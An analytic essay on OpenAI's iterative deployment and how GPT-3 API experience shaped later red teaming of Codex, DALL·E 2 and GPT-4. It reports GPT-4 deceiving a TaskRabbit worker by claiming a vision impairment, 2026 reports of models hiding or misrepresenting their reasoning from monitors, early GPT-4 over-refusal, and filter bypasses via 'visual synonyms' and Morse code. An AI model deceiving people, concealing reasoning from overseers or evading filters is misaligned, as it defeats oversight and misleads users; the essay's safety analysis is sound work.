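Starting with a small group of customers doesn't solve the problem either, because a pilot with a thousandth of the traffic would produce 45,000 outputs a day and run into the failure only about once every three weeks. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model may behave safely in a small beta test and then fail when it handles billions of requests.

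Their proposed remedy is to predict rare failures from a small test in which none may have occurred:

1. Collect some hundreds of prompts of the kind that might cause the failure.
2. For each prompt, estimate the probability that the model's output would be harmful. This can be tiny and still measurable, for instance from the probabilities the model gives to particular words.
3. Take the ten riskiest prompts and work out how quickly the highest risk rises as the number of prompts grows.
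4. Extend that trend to the number of prompts expected after launch.

If the riskiest prompt in a set has a 10<sup>−*k*</sup> chance of causing harm, *k* shrinks by about the same proportion each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. For example, if the riskiest of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm (*k* = 6) and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance (*k* = 4), *k* has fallen by a third. If it keeps falling at that rate, the riskiest of 10,000 prompts will have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 60.

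Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. That is accurate enough for a company to learn that a model which passed its tests may not stay safe for long.

However, the method depends on customers sending the same sort of prompts as the testers. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) notes that a forecast can be wrong when live use includes a rare kind of input missing from the test set. Similarly, a test set of business prompts could have missed what AI Dungeon's players typed. Forecasting helps estimate the scale of a problem someone has anticipated, but live use remains the better way to discover problems no one has thought of.

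### The cost to the public

People who discover a model's faults by using it may also be harmed by them. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*).

Whether an experiment is reckless depends on how the experimenter runs it. Van de Poel regards introducing any really new technology as an experiment on society, and adapts 16 conditions for an acceptable experiment from medical research ethics. He does not require each person's informed consent, because it would be impossible to identify everyone a new technology might affect, and requiring their consent would give each person a veto.

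OpenAI met several of Van de Poel's conditions fairly well. It monitored the experiment, expanded it gradually and could change or stop it. But his first condition is that developers have no other reasonable way to learn about the risks, such as laboratory tests, and nothing OpenAI published about GPT-3 shows that it had exhausted those alternatives. He also requires that the people involved know about the experiment and can leave it, and that vulnerable people get extra protection. The Reddit users who sent kind replies to a bot's invented history of suicidal thoughts did not know about the experiment, could not choose to leave it and had no extra protection.

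OpenAI could reply that delaying a release deprives people of a useful product, and that most of the known harm from this period was limited. This is a reasonable defence of launching before every question has an answer, but a poor one for leaving the public to discover problems that a tester could have found within hours.

### Revenue, context and rivals

OpenAI's power to ban a harmful use is less useful if the company hesitates to use it for fear of losing customers. Commercial pressure also affects testing before release, since each extra month of testing delays sales. But at that stage no customer has built a product on the model, so restrictions are cheaper and easier to impose.

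Shevlane suggests taking some decisions about access away from the companies. Governments could set rules, much as they forbid shops to sell alcohol to children, or an independent body could host models from many developers and decide who gets what access. This would also address the complaint that structured access gives AI companies too much power. Shevlane doubts that publishing models would spread power evenly anyway, since employees can't use workplace surveillance software to monitor their employers.

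Monitoring cannot detect misuse that depends on what happens to the text later, as with Liam Porr's blog, which did not disclose that GPT-3 had written its posts. Application review helped a little, because developers had to say what they wanted GPT-3 for. Ordinary red teaming misses this kind of misuse too, because a tester who reads a bland self-help article will see nothing wrong with it. But researchers can recreate the context, as CSET did when it tested GPT-3's arguments on readers.

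OpenAI's rules also did not apply to other groups' models. Several Chinese research groups built models similar to GPT-3. Connor Leahy of EleutherAI told Shevlane that 99.9% of the damage came from publishing the GPT-3 paper, which showed other researchers how much they could gain by making models bigger. On that view, keeping those findings private would have mattered more than restricting access to the model. Leahy's figure is rhetorical, and his own group was trying to build an open equivalent of GPT-3, so he had reason to think that restricting the model mattered little. Still, OpenAI could not control what others did with the published idea.

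A leak can undo structured access even more quickly. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* reports that Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service in 2022, and that the model leaked 12 days later. Red-team results are more durable. OpenAI can't make a rival adopt its access rules, but if it publishes how its model fails, the rival can check its own model for the same faults.

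### The dispute over GPT-2's history

By 2025 OpenAI had made iterative deployment one of its main safety principles. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company says it once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a sudden leap. The only way to prepare for that was to treat existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", as it did with GPT-2. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, so it considers learning from the current system the best way to make the next one safe, and says that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

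Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's policy research and co-written its 2022 post on misuse, accused the company in March 2025 of rewriting history. According to Nolan, Brundage argued that the GPT-2 release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment because OpenAI published the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one. He wrote that none of the caution came from expecting a sudden leap.

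The earlier record mostly supports Brundage. In its 2019 report on GPT-2, OpenAI justified the delay by citing fake news, impersonation and abuse, none of which involves a leap to general intelligence. Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, told Digital Trends in 2021 that staged release meant releasing a smaller model, waiting to see what happened, and releasing the next size if things looked good. That is very close to iterative deployment, and the main difference is that each step was irreversible, which was a good reason for more care.

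Brundage was more worried about the future than about GPT-2. He thought the post set up a burden of proof under which OpenAI would act only on overwhelming evidence of imminent danger and would "otherwise, just keep shipping". He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

His reading is harsher than the post warrants, since OpenAI also wrote there that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise. But he was right to object to the use of GPT-2 as an example of too much caution. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, argues that the concerns about GPT-2 look silly only in hindsight. Nobody knew what the model would do once released, and a gradual release was a way to find out. If a company treats every precaution as a mistake when nothing goes wrong, it will take fewer of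 them each time and eventually skip one it needs.

### Harm too large to learn from

Iterative deployment works when the harm is small enough to correct. A company that discovers medical spam can ban the spammers and improve its classifier, but banning someone's account does very little after a model has helped them release a dangerous pathogen.

OpenAI answers that gradual progress will give it warning. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company deploys often and changes little each time, and doubted that each OpenAI system would always be so similar to the last. Mowshowitz expects sudden changes, in which a model becomes capable of something new and the old safeguards stop working. He supports iterative deployment for now, provided companies also use it to work out when to stop.

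In an essay quoted in *Comments on OpenAI's Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman wrote that the balance between the benefits and dangers of deployment could shift, and that OpenAI would then "significantly change" its plans. By 2024, according to Stanford eCorner's *Responsible AI Deployment* (2024), he was increasingly worried about how to deploy more capable models responsibly and expected them to need more granular deployment. OpenAI has since suggested limiting some models to trusted users, or releasing a model's inventions instead of the model itself.

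In November 2026, Mills reported for Axios that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful models could be safely released (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 2026). More than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the debates described models that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

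These warnings came from testing before release, when the companies could still decide not to launch, which is a strong argument for such testing. But Mills also reports that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them or write a misleading version of it. If so, a clean test result is weaker evidence of safety than it would have been for GPT-3, which didn't routinely write out its reasoning.

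OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if that required sacrifices. The first part of that reply is true, because unreleased models had already caused serious incidents, including a hack of the AI company Hugging Face. A company testing an unreleased model therefore needs to monitor it, limit what it can access and have a reliable way to shut it off.

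## How the experience fed into later red teaming

More than 50 outside experts tested GPT-4 for dangers before OpenAI released it in March 2023. OpenAI recorded no similar testing for GPT-3. The order of events alone doesn't show that running the API taught the company to red team. Better evidence would be a statement from OpenAI, or the same staff, content categories, classifiers or way of widening access appearing in both the API and the later red teaming. There is some evidence of each, and it suggests that the API influenced how OpenAI trained and released later models more than it influenced the decision to bring in testers.

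### The Codex hazard analysis

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* introduced Codex in July 2021, 13 months after the API opened. It included a hazard analysis, a method engineers normally use for systems whose failure can kill people. The researchers wrote that some of their findings were informed by work on deploying the commercial version of Codex responsibly.

A year later Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022), in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, explained the method in full:

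1. Test what the model can do. Analysts usually know this about a system before they start, but nobody yet understood Codex's abilities and failures well enough. It coped with two or three related variables, struggled with four or more, and did badly at code that runs several processes at once.
2. List the hazards, including those from applications, from poor design and from a model that doesn't do what its user intends.
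3. Rate each hazard's severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and its probability from A (frequent) to E (improbable).
4. Choose controls, rate the hazard again with the controls in place, and decide how to check that they work.

For example, Codex might write software that assumes everyone is either male or female, or that repeats stereotypes about a minority. The team rated this kind of bias 2B, which on their scale means stopping operations and fixing the problem immediately. They estimated that usage rules, blocked outputs, better documentation and more careful selection of training data would reduce it to 2C, a risk that senior managers could accept. They listed red teaming as one way to check those controls.

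Some of the scoring is hard to follow. The team rated the danger of someone using Codex to help build a weapons system 1E, because Codex wasn't capable of it, and 3E after controls such as rate limits. The change from 1 to 3 lowers the severity rating, but a rate limit might only reduce the likelihood of such a disaster.

Much of the analysis clearly came from experience with the API. Khlaaf and colleagues wrote their severity scale for "the use of language model APIs" and intended it for models such as GPT-3 as well as Codex. Their examples of harm, which include racist output and a therapy application that encourages suicide, resemble the dangers OpenAI had described in its chatbot guidelines. They also worried that people would use Codex's suggestions for open-ended text unrelated to code. Three of the five authors, Pamela Mishkin, Gretchen Krueger and Miles Brundage, had also helped write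 OpenAI's March 2022 post on misuse.

There is less sign that records of misuse affected the ratings. Khlaaf and colleagues often had no figures, so they estimated probabilities from their tests of Codex and a qualitative guide. That is understandable, since GPT-3's customers mostly asked for prose rather than code. But the team mentions red teaming in the analysis only as a way to check controls, and doesn't describe what any such exercise found.

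### DALL·E 2: outside testing and a limited preview

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) dates the company's external red teaming from DALL·E 2, a model that generates images from descriptions. In February 2022, OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws in the model, two months before opening it to a limited number of users, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

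The testers were experts in particular fields. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), a paper from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, lists bias, harassment, misinformation and trademarks among the subjects they covered. The testers also found that "visual synonyms", which describe something that looks like a banned subject instead of the subject itself, could get sexually explicit images past the filters. OpenAI strengthened its defences before the release.

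OpenAI then widened access to DALL·E 2 in steps. By 18 May users had made more than 3 million images, and OpenAI had used what it learned to improve its text filters. It planned to admit up to 1,000 more people a week (*DALL·E 2 research preview update*, 2022).

In his August 2022 interview with SuperDataScience, Brundage connected the staged access to OpenAI's experience with GPT-3. He said OpenAI had opened GPT-3 and then Codex, watched how people used them, and grown more comfortable with managing the risks. It was now going through the same cycle with DALL·E 2.

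Brundage's main example of learning from the preview concerned faces. OpenAI at first let people upload and alter pictures of themselves, but later decided this was too risky because someone could upload a picture of another person and put them in a humiliating scene. By August users could generate realistic images of imaginary people but could not generate or alter images of real ones. Brundage thought such judgements were hard to make before seeing how people used the technology. This is a poor example of that difficulty because a tester could have predicted the problem in minutes, and Brundage described the misuse as a possibility without saying that any user had done it.

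The preview was more useful for dealing with bias, although testing had already revealed the problem. Outside testers and researchers helped OpenAI study the model's tendency to generate men when a prompt didn't specify a gender. An attempt to filter out another kind of harm to women had made the model generate fewer women altogether. During the preview, OpenAI changed how the system handled prompts that describe a person without giving a race or gender, such as "firefighter". OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* reported that users were 12 times more likely to say the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change.

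OpenAI had also removed sexual and violent images from DALL·E 2's training data, after filtering GPT-3's less strictly than it might have.

The staff also overlapped. Mishkin, Krueger and Brundage wrote OpenAI's account of DALL·E 2's risks with two others, one of them Girish Sastry, who had discussed GPT-3 and disinformation with CSET's researchers.

### The joint best practices

In June 2022 OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs, which all sold access to language models, jointly published recommendations in *Best practices for deploying language models*. The companies said they had based the recommendations "specifically" on their experience of providing models through an API.

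According to Brundage, the recommendations grew out of discussions around a workshop on disinformation in autumn 2021, presumably the one OpenAI held with CSET and the Stanford Internet Observatory. The companies had already been reading one another's rules and comparing, for instance, how they defined hate speech. The joint document has three parts:

- **Prohibit misuse.** Providers should publish rules and enforce them, for example with rate limits, content filters, approval of applications before launch and monitoring for unusual activity.
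- **Mitigate unintentional harm.** They should evaluate their models comprehensively, reduce bias in training data and document known weaknesses.
- **Work with others.** They should build diverse teams, disclose what they learn about misuse and treat the people who label data with respect.

Anthropic, Google and Microsoft welcomed the effort, as did researchers at CSET and Stanford.

Most of the first part describes how OpenAI ran the GPT-3 API. Red teaming is missing, unless "comprehensive model evaluation" includes it. OpenAI had invited testers to attack DALL·E 2 only four months earlier, so it knew about the practice. The three companies may have listed only what they all did.

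The document is therefore good evidence that OpenAI passed on the API's controls to other companies, but it does little to show that the API led to red teaming. Less than five months later, OpenAI itself stopped following part of the document when it let developers launch without waiting for approval.

### The experts who tested GPT-4

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI began to bring in outside experts that month. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a document on the model's risks and safeguards, the experts came from these fields:

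- fairness, alignment, and industry trust and safety
- disinformation, law, economics, education and healthcare
- chemistry, biological and nuclear risks, and cybersecurity
- human-computer interaction

Outside red teamers tested early versions of GPT-4 with few safeguards, then later versions as OpenAI added more. OpenAI chose which risks to test, revised its plans based on the findings, and repeated this over several rounds. Its own staff ran adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March 2023, a few days before release.

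| Area | What testers found |
|---|---|
| Disinformation | GPT-4 could rival human propagandists in many areas, especially with a human editor |
| Weapons | It could save hours of research compared with search engines, but was often vague or wrong when asked for several steps |
| Cybersecurity | It explained some flaws in short programs and wrote realistic phishing emails when given details about the target, but was poor at building attacks |
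| Chemistry, with other software | It found purchasable chemicals similar to a leukaemia drug, and the same method might work for dangerous compounds |
| Acting alone | Early versions could not copy themselves, gather resources or avoid being shut down |

In the chemistry test, the tester also tried to buy one of the proposed chemicals. The supplier asked for a university or laboratory address instead of a home address, but the compound arrived at the tester's home anyway, possibly because the supplier knew the tester worked at a university. OpenAI's monitoring would probably not have revealed the purchase, because it happened after the text had left the company's servers.

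The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, tested whether GPT-4 could act on its own. In one test, the model messaged a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit for help solving a CAPTCHA. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment. The group did not have the final version of the model and could not fine-tune it, so its reassuring overall result was preliminary.

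Two of the named testers had already written about GPT-3. Andrew Lohn had co-written CSET's study of the model's use for propaganda, and Melanie Subbiah had helped write the GPT-3 paper.

### Choosing what to test

OpenAI chose the experts' fields partly from "prior observed risks" in AI systems and partly from areas where it had seen growing user interest in language models. It must have learned about that interest by watching how people used its products or listening to customers. But for the observed risks, it cited the Codex hazard analysis and a DeepMind-led survey of ethical and social risks, neither of which is a record of what people had done with the API.

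GPT-4's tests also matched GPT-3's known misuse only loosely. Hate, self-harm and erotic content appear in both, and OpenAI cited its March 2022 post as background for them. But that post's first example of unexpected misuse was spam for dubious medical products, and spam isn't among the 12 risks OpenAI listed for GPT-4. OpenAI tested for risks from nuclear and chemical weapons because they would be disastrous, though nothing it had published about GPT-3's customers suggested that they were building such weapons.

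OpenAI asked experienced forecasters how its release plans might speed up competition between AI developers. They predicted that a further six-month delay and less publicity than GPT-3 had received would both reduce this effect. OpenAI added that it had learned from recent releases that limiting publicity has a limited effect, especially when people can easily try a model's new abilities for themselves.

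### How live traffic trained GPT-4

The most concrete contribution from live use was data. OpenAI used customers' prompts to teach GPT-4 which requests to refuse:

1. It took prompts mainly from its production traffic, with users' consent.
2. The Moderation endpoint, GPT-4 itself and human reviewers sorted the prompts into content categories.
3. OpenAI added prompts from red teamers, prompts written by AI and prompts from other datasets.
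4. GPT-4 answered each prompt, and a GPT-4 classifier graded the answer against written rules. It might label the answer a proper refusal, an evasive refusal, disallowed content or a safe reply.
5. Training rewarded GPT-4 for refusing requests that OpenAI knew were harmful and for answering ones it knew were safe.

Ordinary users therefore supplied most of the examples, and red teamers supplied others that might be rare or absent in traffic. Combining the two is useful because a model trained only on experts' attacks might refuse too many innocent requests, and OpenAI had already seen such refusals in early versions of GPT-4.

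OpenAI also used classifiers to remove some erotic text before GPT-4's main training. Its description of this filtering cites work by Markov and colleagues, which had drawn on API traffic, but doesn't mention AI Dungeon.

OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5, its previous model, to comply with requests for disallowed content. It also followed OpenAI's policies 29% more often when responding to sensitive requests, such as those for medical advice. These improvements are large, but they reflect all of GPT-4's training and don't measure the contribution of live traffic. Some of that traffic may also have come from ChatGPT, released in November 2022. On its web page *GPT-4*, OpenAI says it applied lessons from real-world use of previous models, but it doesn't separate the API from ChatGPT.

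The training did not fix everything. When testers asked an early version to express hatred of Jews in a way that Twitter wouldn't take down, it suggested euphemisms. The launch version stopped offering suggestions but still wrote a sentence expressing dislike of Jews.

### Other sources of the practice

Red teaming is much older than language models, and OpenAI's staff knew about it before GPT-3 had any customers. For GPT-4, the company took its definition of red teaming from a report that Brundage and dozens of co-authors, including Krueger, Sastry and Heidy Khlaaf, published in April 2020, two months before the API opened. The staff who link the API to later testing therefore also link that testing to an idea that predates the API.

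In cybersecurity, a red team typically tests how well an organisation withstands an attack. OpenAI acknowledged using the term more loosely, for work that included looking for unusual cases and other faults. It said it was trying to adopt clearer terms, partly to avoid "false assurances", and cited advice from a later paper by Khlaaf. The distinction is useful because 50 experts can find serious faults in a model without testing whether OpenAI would notice someone exploiting them.

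OpenAI's later red teaming also drew on its experience with GPT-2. Researchers from the Middlebury Institute had worked with OpenAI on its 2019 report about that model, so the company was already asking outsiders about misuse. Brundage said the main question with GPT-2 was how to publish it responsibly. With GPT-3, OpenAI also had to decide what chatbots to allow and when a medical use was high-risk. The API made the questions more specific, which would have helped later testers decide what to try.

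Other companies were also red teaming language models in 2022, without OpenAI's experience of running an API. Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic had 324 crowdworkers try to get harmful output from models with 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters. The workers made 38,961 attacks, about 80% of which came from roughly 50 people. At each turn, workers saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. Anthropic used these choices to train a model that scores how harmless a reply is, then used it to make other models safer.

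The workers found that only models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind InstructGPT, became harder to attack as they got larger. Models that had been shown examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant were not significantly harder to attack than plain ones, although Anthropic's earlier tests with fixed questions had suggested that such examples worked well. This result, which Anthropic got without having any customers, is good evidence for adversarial testing.

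Anthropic's work wasn't wholly independent of GPT-3, however, because Tom Brown, Ben Mann and Dario Amodei had worked on the GPT-3 paper before this one. In February 2022, DeepMind instead had one language model write attacks on another. According to Ganguli and colleagues, this exposed offensive remarks about groups of people and leaks of private training data.

OpenAI would therefore probably have started red teaming at about this time even if it had never opened the API. Its own account fits that view. Ahmad and colleagues write in a footnote that "preliminary risk assessments" for the launches of GPT-3 and Codex "laid the groundwork" for external red teaming. This is OpenAI's most explicit statement of a link, but it mentions only those assessments, not the lessons of live use.

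### Live use in OpenAI's later testing

OpenAI had made external testing a regular part of major releases by November 2024, when Ahmad and colleagues described how it worked. Two of the four authors, Mishkin and Sandhini Agarwal, had co-written the March 2022 post.

OpenAI starts red teaming by deciding which harms to look for. It considers past problems with its content rules, the uses it expects, and early tests showing where a new model may be more capable. Experience from live use helps most with identifying past problems, and it also helps OpenAI anticipate uses. It can't help much with new abilities, because nobody outside the company has used them yet.

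OpenAI then decides which version of a model the testers should get:

| Version | What testers can learn | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, without safeguards | What the model can do and how dangerous it might be | It may be hard to use, and the finished product will behave differently |
| Before release, with some safeguards | Whether it refuses harmful requests | It still differs from the finished product |
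| Before release, with safeguards in the model and the system | Whether protections around the model work too | It may lack detection and enforcement |
| After release | How the complete service copes with misuse | Users already have access |

The last row describes the kind of test OpenAI staff ran when they tried developers' GPT-3 applications. Such testing is still necessary because testers can't fully check a misuse-detection system until it is running. But Ahmad and colleagues list it as one of four options, and OpenAI no longer relies on it to discover what a model will do.

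When testers finish, OpenAI checks their findings against its usage policies, its moderation categories and the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. If no policy covers a problem, staff decide whether to write one or change the model's behaviour. In 2021 OpenAI had to make such decisions about AI Dungeon while people were playing the game.

OpenAI also turns testers' prompts into automatic tests. Testers of DALL·E 3, a later image model, found weaknesses involving misleading images, self-harm and sexually explicit content. OpenAI had GPT-4 write many similar prompts, then used a GPT-4 classifier to check that the system refused them or rewrote them safely. In August 2022, Markov and colleagues had proposed a similar red-teaming process, modelled on the one they used to label live traffic, but it isn't clear whether OpenAI built it. Customers' prompts supplied examples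 of rare problems for the first content classifiers, and testers' prompts can now supply such examples before launch.

Some abilities are new, so testers have to try them before customers do. Testers of GPT-4o, which can hold spoken conversations, found that it sometimes unintentionally imitated the user's voice. OpenAI could not have learned this from GPT-3's text traffic. It used the testers' recordings to develop safeguards and to check whether the model departed from its assigned voice.

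Other tests should be done before release because the harm could be too great. Before OpenAI released its o1 models in 2024, scientists assessed how well the models could write procedures for biological experiments. The tests that reportedly alarmed staff at OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 also involved unreleased models.

Testing before release still misses problems. GPT-4's testers found that it could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, and OpenAI studied this ability further. Yet Shane Jones, a software engineer, later found that GPT-4 sometimes forwarded image requests in Morse code that it would have refused in English. OpenAI credited Jones as the first to identify the problem publicly.

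Ahmad and colleagues add that a test result may go out of date when OpenAI changes a model, and that publishing a successful attack may help people repeat it. They also expect testing to get harder, because as models become more capable in specialised fields, testers need more knowledge to judge whether an answer is dangerous. Monitoring live use has the same difficulty, because someone still has to recognise a dangerous answer.
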